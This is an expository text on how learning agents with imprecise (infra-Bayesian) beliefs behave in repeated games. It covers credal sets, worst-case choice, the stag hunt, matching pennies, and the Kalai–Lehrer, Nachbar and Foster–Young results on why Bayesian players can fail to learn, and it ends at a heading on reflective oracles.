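# How learning agents with imprecise beliefs behave when they play each other

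## Repeated games, learning and imprecise beliefs

The theory of learning in games studies players who play each other repeatedly, start without knowing how the others will behave, and adjust as they watch. Most of this theory gives each player either a single probability distribution over what the others might do, or no beliefs at all and only a rule for reacting to past rewards. A smaller, newer line of work gives players imprecise beliefs, which are sets of probability distributions. A player with such a belief can rate each course of action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. Proofs show that a single player of this kind can perform well in environments too complex to model fully. Other players are such an environment, at least when they are as capable as the learner. But nobody has yet worked out what happens, for games in general, when several of these learners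 play each other.

### Repeated games and policies

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, called the stage game, many times. The stage game G = (A₁, …, Aₙ; r₁, …, rₙ) gives each player i a finite set of actions Aᵢ and a reward function rᵢ, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. After each round, all players see every action taken. If a(t) is the combination of actions in round t, the players share the history h = (a(0), …, a(t−1)) at the start of that round.

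A policy πᵢ : h ↦ πᵢ(h) ∈ ΔAᵢ is a rule that assigns to every history a next action, or probabilities for the next action. Here ΔAᵢ is the set of probability distributions over Aᵢ. Examples of policies are "always do the same thing" and tit-for-tat, under which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last action.

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), an essay that develops an idea of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, treats this set-up as a problem in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards which actions to take. For each player, the other players are the environment and their actions are its observations. Each player knows its own reward function but need not know anyone else's. A player who does not know what the others want cannot deduce what they will do and has to find out by playing.

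Each round of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Player i's payoff in the whole game is then Uᵢ = (1 − γ) · E[rᵢ(a(0)) + γ rᵢ(a(1)) + γ² rᵢ(a(2)) + …], where E is the expected value and the factor 1 − γ keeps the total on the scale of a single round. The first ten rounds carry about 65 per cent of the weight when γ = 0.9, but less than 10 per cent when γ = 0.99. Results about learning mostly concern the limit in which γ approaches 1, because any fixed number of rounds that a player spends learning then has almost no weight in the total payoff.

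### Three games and four yardsticks

Three stage games will recur. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbit. If both choose stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0, and one who chooses rabbit gets 3 whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ.

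| Game | Payoffs (first player, second player) | Nash equilibria of one round | Pareto-efficient outcomes of one round | Maximin payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | both stag (4, 4); stag against rabbit (0, 3); rabbit against stag (3, 0); both rabbit (3, 3) | both stag; both rabbit; each hunts stag with probability 3/4 | both stag | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate (2, 2); cooperate against defect (0, 3); defect against cooperate (3, 0); both defect (1, 1) | both defect | all except mutual defection | 1 |
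| Matching pennies | coins match (1, −1); coins differ (−1, 1) | each shows heads with probability 1/2 | all | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a profile of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone: Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative π′ᵢ, where π₋ᵢ denotes the other players' policies. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Repetition adds equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both follow tit-for-tat earn 2 each per round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of 3 − 2γ, which exceeds 2 only if γ is below 1/2. (Alternating between defection and cooperation yields 3/(1 + γ), with the same threshold.) Mutual tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium for patient players (γ ≥ 1/2), and so is permanent mutual defection. The definition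 of equilibrium does not determine which of the two learners will reach, or whether they will reach either.

An outcome with payoffs u is Pareto-efficient if no attainable u′ has u′ᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every player and u′ⱼ > uⱼ for at least one. Efficiency rules out little in the prisoner's dilemma, where even the exploitation of a lone cooperator is efficient, and nothing in matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the stag hunt, the only efficient outcome is for both players to hunt the stag.

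The last two yardsticks measure what a player can count on. The maximin payoff, max over αᵢ of min over a₋ᵢ of rᵢ(αᵢ, a₋ᵢ), is the most that player i can guarantee itself by choosing probabilities αᵢ for its actions, even if the others coordinate against it. The minmax payoff, min over α₋ᵢ of max over aᵢ of rᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ), is the lowest payoff to which the others, randomising independently, can hold a player who responds optimally. For two players the two payoffs are equal, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, but with three players they can differ. Suppose Ann and two opponents each call heads or tails, and Ann wins 1 unless both opponents make the same call as she does. If the opponents can coordinate in secret, they can toss one coin and both call the result, and Ann wins half the time whatever she does. If they toss separate fair coins, both match her call only a quarter of the time, and no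 other independent choice of probabilities holds her to a lower payoff when she responds optimally. Ann's maximin payoff is therefore 1/2 and her minmax payoff is 3/4.

### Credal sets and worst-case choice

A player in the stag hunt may have some idea of how the partner will behave without being able to assign an exact probability to it. A credal set can represent such a belief. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a credal set as a nonempty closed convex set C of probability distributions over the possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, a distribution is given by a single probability, so the credal set is an interval such as [0.5, 0.9].

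A set of distributions is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. Convexity is less restrictive than it looks, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so adding all the mixtures to a set doesn't change the lowest expected reward over it. A hunter who thinks the chance of stag is either exactly 0.5 or exactly 0.9 will therefore always act as if every value in between were also possible.

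Worst-case choice, or maximin choice, picks the action x with the highest v(x) = min over P in C of E_P[r(x, y)], where y is the uncertain outcome (here, what the partner does) and E_P is the expectation under the distribution P. In the infra-Bayesian literature, Murphy is the name for whatever selects the worst distribution in the set C. Murphy is a device for computing a guarantee. If nobody is working against the agent, it does at least as well as that guarantee and often better.

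These ideas are older than their use in learning theory. The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, as Kosoy and Pathak recount, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around them. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler justified the choice rule by showing that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms must behave as though she held a set of distributions and maximised the worst case over it. The distinctive axiom is a taste for hedging, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a coin toss between them at least as much as either.

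A prior over priors is equivalent to a precise prior, so it differs from a credal set. An agent with a precise prior holds one distribution and knows the expected reward of every action. Suppose a hunter spreads her belief evenly over all the chances between 0.5 and 0.9. For the next round, these average to 0.7, and she acts on that. Over many rounds, what she sees early on changes what she expects later, but her belief is still one distribution over histories. Kosoy made this point in an interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that averaging over distributions always leaves the agent with a definite prediction about everything, including matters on which it has no grounds for one.

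Having imprecise beliefs is different from being risk-averse. A risk-averse person dislikes a spread of outcomes whose probabilities she knows, and game theorists already account for that in the reward numbers. An example from Daniel Ellsberg shows the difference. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls; another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns and wins a prize if the ball is that colour. If she has a single belief about the second urn, it must give at least one colour a probability of 1/2 or more, so betting on that colour is at least as good as any bet on the first urn, however risk-averse she is. An agent whose credal set for the second urn is the whole interval [0, 1] rates either bet on it at 0, so it strictly prefers the first urn whichever colour it has to name.

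Matching pennies shows the same thing in a game. Suppose the first player believes that the second shows heads with a probability somewhere in [0.3, 0.6]. If he shows heads, the worst case is 0.3 and he expects −0.4. If he shows tails, the worst case is 0.6 and he expects −0.2. If he tosses a fair coin, he expects 0 at every point of the interval. So he strictly prefers to randomise, whereas a player with a precise belief is at best indifferent. This preference depends on Murphy not seeing how the coin lands. If Murphy can see it, the most the player can guarantee is −0.2, by showing tails. Diffractor (the pen name of Alex Appel) and Kosoy work with deterministic policies in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) partly for this reason, since a randomising agent tacitly assumes a source of random bits that the rest of the world cannot read.

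In play over many rounds, an agent with a credal set has to judge whole policies in advance. If it instead compares worst cases afresh after each observation, it can lose its reason to follow its original plan. Diffractor and Kosoy give an example in which the agent sees how a fair coin lands and then calls heads or tails. There are two possible environments, with no probabilities assigned to them. In the first, the agent earns 1 if its call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, while after heads it earns 1 for calling tails and 0 for calling heads. Always calling tails has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Matching the coin has an expected reward of 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to always call tails.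 But if the coin lands heads and the agent only then compares worst cases, it finds 0 for either call and has no reason to keep to the plan. This comparison leaves out what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which was more in the first environment than in the second. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy and Appel built by bringing imprecise probability into reinforcement learning, restores consistency by generalising credal sets so that a belief also includes the rewards on branches that did not happen.

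### The stag hunt with imprecise beliefs

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, a hunter expects 4p from stag and 3 from rabbit, so stag is better when p exceeds 3/4. A hunter with the precise belief p = 0.8 expects 3.2 from stag and therefore hunts it.

Let the belief now be the credal set [0.5, 0.9]. It contains 0.8, and most of what it allows is fairly encouraging. But the expected reward from stag runs from 2 at one end to 3.6 at the other, the worst case is 2, and rabbit pays 3 for certain. This hunter goes after rabbit. (A precise belief of 0.5 would have had the same effect. In this game one end of the interval is the worst case for stag, and rabbit has no worst case at all, which is why the hunter gains nothing from randomising here as the player of matching pennies did.)

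If both hunters believe that the probability of the other hunting stag lies in [0.5, 0.9], both hunt rabbit in every round for as long as they keep that belief. This behaviour is evidence against the belief. If each hunter takes the interval to hold in every round, whatever has happened before, then the probability that the partner hunts rabbit ten times in a row is at most 1 in 1,024 under every distribution the belief allows.

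Some intervals [a, b] escape this when both hunters hold the same one. If a is below 3/4, both hunt rabbit, so the true chance of stag is 0 and the interval contains it only if a = 0. If a is above 3/4, both hunt stag, so the true chance is 1 and the interval contains it only if b = 1. At exactly 3/4, the hunters are indifferent and may choose either. Apart from that case, the shared beliefs that remain consistent with the play they produce lead to a payoff of 3 each if a = 0 and 4 each if a is above 3/4 and b = 1. Worst-case choice itself does not favour the beliefs with the higher payoff.

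No play can contradict the widest interval, [0, 1], because it excludes nothing. But under this belief, hunting stag has a worst-case payoff of 0, so two agents who hold it hunt rabbits in every round. Each earns 3 per round, when both could earn 4 by hunting stag.

### From beliefs to learners

To learn from watching ten rabbits go by, a hunter needs hypotheses other than [0.5, 0.9]. A robust learner starts with a class H of imprecise hypotheses, usually with a prior over them, and judges each policy by its worst case. Each hypothesis gives a credal set over the learner's next observation for every history and every action the learner can take. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this is much like ordinary Bayesian learning, with a convex set of distributions wherever the Bayesian would have a single one. The simplest robust learners discard a hypothesis when the other players do something it rules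 out. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* also gives every agent a hypothesis under which anything may happen, the counterpart of [0, 1], so that at least one hypothesis always remains.

Learning theorists call a problem realizable when the true environment μ is among the learner's hypotheses (μ ∈ H). A robust learner needs a much weaker condition: some hypothesis h ∈ H must allow the true environment (μ ∈ h), but h may leave most of that environment undescribed. For example, h might be the hypothesis that the partner hunts stag in every even-numbered round, with the odd rounds left unspecified. Even if the partner's behavior in odd rounds is far too complex for the learner to compute, the learner can hunt stag in even rounds and rabbit in odd ones, earning an average of 3.5, half a point more than the maximin payoff. A Bayesian would have to hold some distribution over the partner's behavior in the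 odd rounds, very likely a wrong one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a useful hypothesis has to describe how the other player reacts. Defection earns one point more than cooperation whether the other player cooperates or defects, so no interval for the other's next move can by itself make cooperation attractive. The hypothesis that the opponent plays tit-for-tat can, because it implies that defecting today lowers the learner's payoff tomorrow. A robust learner's hypotheses therefore refer to histories of play, and the learner compares policies, whereas the hunter above needed only one number.

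Regret measures how far a learner's expected total reward falls short of a benchmark. Over T rounds it is R(T) = T·B − E[r(1) + … + r(T)], where r(t) is the learner's reward in round t and B is the benchmark reward per round. Suppose a hunter takes rabbit in each of 100 rounds while the partner hunts stag in 80 of them. The hunter earns 300. The best fixed action in hindsight was stag, which would have earned 320 had the partner behaved the same way, so the regret against that benchmark is 20. Kosoy and Pathak instead use the worst-case value V* of the true hypothesis, which is what an agent could guarantee if it knew that hypothesis but not how Murphy would choose what it leaves open. If the true hypothesis here is the interval [0.5, 0.9], V* is 3 and the hunter's regret is 0. This benchmark is easier to meet, and for some classes of imprecise hypotheses there are learners whose regret per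 round against it goes to zero.

### The open problem

Suppose n players repeatedly play an arbitrary stage game G. Each player i has a class Hᵢ of imprecise hypotheses, a prior over that class, and a learning rule. Under this rule, the player's regret per round, measured against the worst-case value of any true hypothesis in Hᵢ, vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The players need not share a class or a prior, or know what the others want. For each γ, this setup determines every player's policy and hence a vector of payoffs (U₁, …, Uₙ). Which vectors can arise in the limit as γ approaches 1? In particular, are they payoffs of a Nash equilibrium, are they Pareto-efficient, and does play converge at all?

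Each learner's individual guarantee leaves most of this undecided. A learner is guaranteed the value of a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true, and in a game, whether a hypothesis about the other players is true depends on what they learn, which depends on what the learner itself does. The only hypothesis certain to be true is the one that allows any behavior, and its value is just the maximin payoff, which is 3 in the stag hunt, where 4 is possible, and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players could get 2. A strong answer would be a theorem showing that good single-player guarantees are enough to determine the outcome, whatever algorithm provides them. But the outcome may instead depend on the particular learning rule and priors, in which case one would have to study them case by case or add requirements that only make sense for agents that interact.

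Work on this question comes mainly from Kosoy, research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), and her colleagues there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out her research programme, which aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She hopes such a theory would make it possible to prove, under stated assumptions, that a given AI design will act on its users' values. The theory has to cover interactions between agents, since an AI system deals with its users and with other AI systems, and the users deal with one another. The agenda names two possible kinds of result: convergence to a game-theoretic solution concept, or a lower bound on what each player earns in the long run. The group finds robust learning promising because the usual Bayesian approach requires each player's prior to give positive probability to what the other players actually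 do (a "grain of truth"), and players of equal complexity cannot in general meet that condition. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated funding proposal for the laboratory, lists multi-agency as one of three main areas of work and describes several approaches that use infra-Bayesianism to get around this obstacle.

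## Why Bayesian players can fail to learn each other's behaviour

A Bayesian player in a repeated game starts with one probability distribution over the policies that the other players might follow. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every round and always plays a best response to it. If such players reliably learned to predict each other, imprecise beliefs would be much less necessary. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that the players do learn this under one assumption about their priors, but that assumption is hard to meet.

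### The Kalai–Lehrer theorem

The theorem applies to repeated games with any number of players. Let μ be the distribution over infinite histories that the players' policies actually produce, and let μᵢ be the distribution that player i expects, given its own policy and its beliefs about the others.

The theorem assumes that μ is absolutely continuous with respect to every μᵢ. This means that any set E of infinite histories to which a player gives probability 0 has true probability 0, so μᵢ(E) = 0 implies μ(E) = 0. Absolute continuity can fail even if every player gives every finite history positive probability. For example, a player who is certain that the opponent shows heads with probability 0.6 in each round gives every finite sequence positive probability, but gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of heads of 1/2, which has probability 1 if the opponent tosses a fair coin.

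A grain of truth is a stronger condition than absolute continuity. It requires μᵢ = λμ + (1 − λ)ν for some λ strictly between 0 and 1 and some distribution ν, which holds if the player's prior gives the others' actual policies probability λ. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) expresses the difference as a bound on how many times more probable any event can be under μ than under μᵢ. A grain of truth guarantees such a bound, but absolute continuity alone does not.

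Now suppose that absolute continuity holds and every player best-responds to its beliefs. Then, with probability 1, for every ε > 0 there is a round after which play always stays close to equilibrium in the following sense. The distribution of the remaining play is within ε of the distribution that some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would produce. (Two distributions are within ε of each other if no event differs in probability by more than ε.)

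The proof begins with a theorem about a single observer, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to the observer's belief, then the observer's forecasts of the whole future merge with the true conditional probabilities. Under a grain of truth, this follows from how the ratio μ(h)/μᵢ(h) behaves as the history h grows. The ratio can never exceed 1/λ, and with probability 1 it converges to a positive limit. Every round in which the two distributions disagree about what comes next changes the ratio, so once it has almost stopped changing, the distributions must nearly agree.

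The bound also limits the number of mistakes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures a forecast's error as the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the forecast one. The expected errors of all rounds add up to at most ln(1/λ), or about 4.6 if λ is 1/100. Forecasting heads with probability 0.9 when the coin is fair is an error of 0.51, so on average a player with this prior makes a mistake of that size at most about nine times.

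Each player maximises its expected payoff under μᵢ. Discounting limits the weight of the distant future, so once μᵢ is close to μ, the payoff a player expects is close to the one it will get. Each player is then best-responding to beliefs that are nearly right about everything that will happen.

The players may still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player defects until the other cooperates and would then cooperate forever, but each believes that the other will defect whatever happens. Both defect in every round and predict each other's moves perfectly, so neither learns that cooperating once would have made the other cooperate forever. These policies are not an equilibrium for patient players, but they produce the same play as the equilibrium in which both always defect. *Belief Learning*, a survey of this literature,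 describes how Kalai and Lehrer handled the general case by replacing the others' reactions to a deviation with the reactions that the deviating player had expected. That player expected to gain nothing from deviating, so with these replacements it would gain nothing, and actual play stays the same.

The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The equilibrium is one of the repeated game, and when players are patient, both permanent cooperation and permanent defection are equilibrium outcomes of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Play may also drift from near one equilibrium to near another. It does not have to approach any exact equilibrium, as Levy showed with a six-player game. In his example, four of the players make an error of size δₙ³ about another player's action on the n-th occasion of a certain kind, and this shifts their own randomisation by δₙ. Levy picks the δₙ, for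 example proportional to 1/√n, so that the sum of δₙ³ is finite, which preserves the grain of truth, while the sum of δₙ² is infinite. Someone who saw the entire infinite history could then distinguish this play with certainty from that of any exact equilibrium. Levy left open whether the same can happen in two-player games.

### A breakdown in matching pennies

In matching pennies, one player (the matcher) wins when the coins match, and the other (the mismatcher) wins when they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other either always shows heads or always shows tails, and gives each possibility some probability. After one round, only one hypothesis is left, so each is certain of the other's next move. The winner of the round therefore shows the same side again, and the loser switches. For instance, if both showed heads, the matcher repeats heads and the mismatcher switches to tails.

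So in the second round, the player that won the first sees a move it had given probability 0. Updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero, so it has no belief left to act on. The player that lost the first round sees what it expected and wins. Greater patience would not help, because neither player thinks its own moves influence the other's.

Each player here believes that the other will show the same side in every round. If that were true, each would know the other's policy after one round. The best response to this belief is to watch the first move and react to it. But a player who reacts follows neither of the policies that its opponent considers possible, so absolute continuity fails.

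A larger set of hypotheses can get rid of the impossible observation without solving the problem. Suppose each player instead believes that the other tosses a coin with an unknown chance q of heads, and has a uniform prior over q. After k heads in t rounds, it forecasts heads with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2). This is a version of fictitious play, a learning rule under which a player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Every finite history now has positive probability. But a matcher who has seen six heads in ten rounds forecasts heads with probability 7/12 and shows heads for certain. Unless its forecast is exactly 1/2, each player chooses a definite side while expecting the other to toss a coin. In matching pennies, each player's long-run frequency of heads approaches 1/2, as it would in equilibrium, but the players' forecasts of each other's next move stay far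 off.

### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), the economist John Nachbar showed that this mismatch between beliefs and best responses is common. His *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003, final version 2005) extended the result to players who randomise and optimise only approximately.

His theorem concerns two players and two sets of policies: Σ₁, which contains the policies player 2 thinks player 1 might follow, and Σ₂, which contains the policies player 1 thinks player 2 might follow. Beliefs are learnable if, whenever both players follow policies from these sets, each player's forecasts of the next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing fraction of rounds. Beliefs are consistent if, for every ε > 0, Σ₁ contains an ε-best response to player 1's belief and Σ₂ contains one to player 2's, so that each player can optimise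 to within ε by following a policy its opponent has considered.

The remaining condition, diversity, prevents the sets from leaving out simple variants of the policies they contain. If Σ₁ contains a deterministic policy, Σ₂ must contain every relabelled copy of it. A relabelled copy makes the same calculation but plays, for example, tails where the original plays heads, though it may depart from this in a vanishing fraction of rounds. For each randomised policy, the same set must also contain a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the randomised policy gives at least some fixed probability. Sets defined by a common limit on complexity satisfy the condition, such as all policies that remember the last k rounds or all policies that a computer program can carry out, and so does the set containing only "always heads" and "always tails".

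Nachbar proved that for a large class of games no beliefs are learnable, consistent and diverse at once. This holds at every discount factor if each player's minmax payoff exceeds the most the player can guarantee without randomising. It also holds for sufficiently impatient players if neither has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does).

For any deterministic policy the matcher might use, the proof constructs what Nachbar calls an evil twin, a policy for the opponent that always shows the opposite of the side the matcher's policy will show next. The twin is a relabelled copy of the matcher's policy, so by diversity the matcher considers it possible. By learnability, a matcher who met the twin would come to forecast its moves. It would then foresee losing every round if it kept to its policy, although some reply to any forecast is worth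 at least 0. The policy is therefore not a best response to the matcher's belief, because following it would mean losing repeatedly in a situation the matcher considers possible. This is true even if the opponent never plays the twin. The argument rules out every deterministic policy in the set. It also rules out the randomised ones, because if a randomised policy were nearly optimal, its deterministic companion would be too.

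In other games, the twin takes the action that is worst for the player given the action the player is about to take. The player then gets no more than the best payoff a single action can guarantee, while an optimising player always expects at least its minmax payoff.

The theorem covers the three stage games to different extents. In matching pennies, a single action guarantees only −1, which is below the minmax payoff of 0, so the impossibility holds at every discount factor. In the stag hunt, neither action is weakly dominant, so the theorem covers impatient players. It doesn't cover patient ones, because rabbit alone guarantees the minmax payoff of 3. This gap matters for results about what happens as players become very patient, though Nachbar knew of no game with the same gap where all three conditions hold. The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant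 there and an impatient player can always defect, whatever it believes.

### Why more hypotheses are not enough

Beliefs that allow for every possible policy would be diverse and consistent, so by the theorem they cannot be learnable. This can also be shown directly. Any prior, however elaborate, gives a forecast after every history. Suppose an opponent always shows whichever side the forecast makes less likely, or either side if they are equally likely. Every forecast will then be off by at least 1/2, forever. Adding this opponent to the hypotheses changes the prior and therefore the forecasts, so a new opponent can be constructed in the same way.

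Smaller sets of strategies have the opposite problem, because they can be learned but can leave out a player's best response. Any countable set is learnable under a prior that gives each of its members a positive probability. But if both players believe that the other remembers only the last k rounds, the best response requires a memory longer than k. Raising k for both players doesn't help, because the best response then requires a memory longer than the new k. *Belief Learning* shows, in effect, that players whose beliefs are learnable and consistent must already have excluded some of the variants that diversity demands, so their priors contain part of the coordination found in an equilibrium.

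Kosoy and Pathak describe the same problem in terms of regret. A learner that does well against every policy in a class may not belong to that class, and if two such learners meet, at least one faces a policy outside its hypotheses. They say that finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is still an open problem. As a partial answer, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a very wide class of hypotheses with a grain of truth. Another partial answer is to make the hypotheses imprecise.

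### When players do not know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's theorem allows narrow beliefs that happen to be right. If both players of matching pennies toss fair coins and each is certain that the other does, they forecast correctly and neither can do better. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) ruled out this possibility by making the players unsure where the equilibrium is. In their opening example, the players win ice cream, milk shakes, cokes and chips instead of money, and neither knows how much the other likes each one.

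Formally, chance adds a small random number to every payoff once, before play begins. These numbers are independent, come from a continuous density on [−λ/2, λ/2], and each player sees only its own. Suppose first that players care only about the current round and that both of their forecasts are nearly right. They cannot both intend to show a definite side, because one of them would then foresee losing and would switch. Nor can just one of them, because the other would foresee that side and respond with a definite side of its own. So both must be randomising, and a rational player randomises only if it is exactly indifferent. If the matcher forecasts heads with probability p, this means that

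p(1 + ω₁₁) + (1 − p)(−1 + ω₁₂) = p(−1 + ω₂₁) + (1 − p)(1 + ω₂₂),

where the ω's are the random additions to its payoffs, with the matcher's own side as the first index. For given payoffs, only one value of p satisfies the equation. But a forecast depends only on the history of play, and there are only countably many finite histories, so only countably many values of p can ever come up. The probability that any of them is the right one is 0. Almost surely, then, nobody is ever indifferent, and in every round somebody's forecast is badly wrong.

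Patient players are harder to analyse because they might follow complicated conditional plans that are predictable for a while. Foster and Young argue that if both players learned to predict, their forecasts would eventually be accurate for a long stretch. Each player can guarantee itself roughly 0 by tossing a fair coin, and the two payoffs add up to roughly 0, so neither can expect to earn much more than 0 from then on. If one player were almost certain to show a particular side, the other could win that round and toss fair coins afterwards, and so expect to earn more than this. Both players must therefore randomise in every round of the stretch, which requires each to be indifferent between showing heads m times in a row and showing tails m times in a row. But if both of a player's payoffs for heads rise by the same amount w, the advantage of heads rises with w when m is large. The two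 plans are therefore equally good for at most one value of w, and the probability of drawing that value is again 0.

The theorem covers every two-player zero-sum game in which all Nash equilibria give positive probability to every action, provided that λ is small. It allows any beliefs, any discount factors below 1 and any way of learning from observed actions. For almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the mean squared error of its predictions does not go to zero, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game only occasionally, if at all. For any finite game with normally distributed amounts added to the payoffs, Foster and Young show only that this failure has positive probability.

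### What the failures depend on

Foster and Young's argument depends on players optimising exactly. A player who will give up a tiny amount of expected payoff can randomise without being indifferent. In smooth fictitious play, the chance of an action rises gradually with its expected payoff. Suppose a matcher chooses each side with probability proportional to e raised to twice that side's expected payoff. If it forecasts heads with probability 0.52, it shows heads with probability 0.54, whereas an exact optimiser would show heads for certain. This lowers its expected payoff by less than 0.04. According to *Belief Learning*, an approximately optimising version of fictitious play comes close to equilibrium play in all zero-sum games, in all games where the players' interests coincide, and in some other classes. In matching pennies, the players' forecasts that heads and tails are nearly equally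 likely eventually become accurate.

Nachbar's theorem still holds when players optimise only approximately, as long as the approximation is close enough. However, the theorem rules out a certain kind of belief, and players can still converge without consistent beliefs. Smooth fictitious players each believe that their opponent chooses actions with fixed probabilities. This is false while both are still adjusting to each other, but the error matters less and less as play continues.

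Players can also avoid this failure by not being strictly Bayesian. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Foster and Young let each player hold a hypothesis about the other's policy, test it frequently against recent play and adopt a new one when it fails. The players' policies are always approximate best responses to their current hypotheses, and play is close to equilibrium most of the time. A Bayesian player cannot replace its hypothesis in this way, because it would have to abandon its prior.

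People can also disagree about what counts as successful prediction. Suppose the players know how each other's policy depends on payoffs, but not what those payoffs are. A forecast of 50:50 may then be the best they can make, even though the opponent has a definite intention. In equilibrium, an outsider who knew the payoffs but not the policies would see play that looked more and more like an equilibrium of the actual game. Foster and Young still count the players' forecasts as a failure, because they are wrong about almost every particular opponent. If the possible payoffs are few enough for the true ones to have positive prior probability, players in an equilibrium of the game with unknown payoffs do come to predict their actual opponent, so they succeed by either standard. But this result assumes that the players are in such an equilibrium, which is much of what learning was supposed to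 explain.

None of these impossibility theorems measures how much the players lose. Someone who has no idea what the opponent will do in matching pennies can toss a fair coin and expect 0, the maximin payoff. But a player who trusts bad forecasts can do worse. If an opponent can calculate the forecasts of a player who uses fictitious play, the opponent knows which side that player will show next and can win every round, except when the forecasts make both sides equally good. The player then gets −1 in each round it loses. Once a player's forecasts are nearly right about the whole future, best-responding to them earns the player nearly its maximin payoff or more.

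### Where Bayesian learners with wrong models settle

If the truth is not among a Bayesian's hypotheses, its belief will often concentrate on whichever of them comes closest. The statistician Robert Berk studied this effect in 1966, and in 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo built an equilibrium concept on it. For a player with hypotheses θ about how an opponent chooses actions, while the opponent's actual probabilities are σ, closeness is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

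K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) ln(σ(a)/θ(a)).

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses with the lowest K, and which hypotheses those are depends on how everyone actually behaves. If a player's hypotheses include the truth, the lowest K is 0 and the player's forecasts are correct, as in a Nash equilibrium. In Kalai and Lehrer's account beliefs become correct, whereas in Esponda and Pouzo's they become only as accurate as the hypotheses permit.

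In the stag hunt, suppose each hunter's hypotheses are that the partner hunts stag with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.7. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if that probability is above 3/4, so both hunt rabbit. Each sees the other hunt rabbit, becomes convinced that the probability is 0.2, and keeps hunting rabbit. Mutual stag hunting is not a Berk–Nash equilibrium for these hunters, because even if both hunted stag, the closest hypothesis would be 0.7, under which rabbit is better. If the hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.9, mutual stag hunting and mutual rabbit hunting are both equilibria, and which one the hunters reach depends on their priors.

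Esponda and Pouzo show, under some technical conditions, that if such learners' behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But it may never settle down. Suppose each player in matching pennies considers only two hypotheses, that the other shows heads with probability 0.9 or with probability 0.1. In one equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, at random, and consider the two hypotheses equally likely. But a learner who starts with those beliefs and sees just one more head than tails gives odds of nine to one in favour of the first hypothesis and forecasts heads with probability 0.82.

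A Berk–Nash equilibrium also does not guarantee a player its maximin payoff. Suppose a hunter considers only two hypotheses, that its partner hunts stag with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.9. Under either one, the hunter always hunts stag. If the partner in fact always takes rabbit, the hunter grows ever more certain of 0.8, which is closer to the truth, and earns 0 in every round, although taking rabbit would have earned 3.

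## Reflective oracles: beliefs that contain the other players

A Bayesian player's forecasts can settle on wrong values only if none of its hypotheses is true. One remedy is to keep its beliefs precise but enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the players themselves and the way they learn.

Kalai and Lehrer already knew a small set of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each round t, the set contains a policy g_t that cooperates before round t and defects from then on, but starts defecting earlier if the other player does. It also contains g_∞, which never defects first. A player who believes the other follows one of these policies does best to cooperate until the other's defection looks imminent, and then to defect forever. This best response is itself in the set, whatever the prior. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up cooperating forever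 or defecting forever.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if tit-for-tat is added to this set, the best response lies outside it. They looked for a much larger set that still contains its own best responses. The set of all policies that a computer program can carry out does not work, because no program can compute the best response to a prior over all of them. If each player instead tries to predict the other by running the other's program, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither player ever finishes.

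### What a reflective oracle answers

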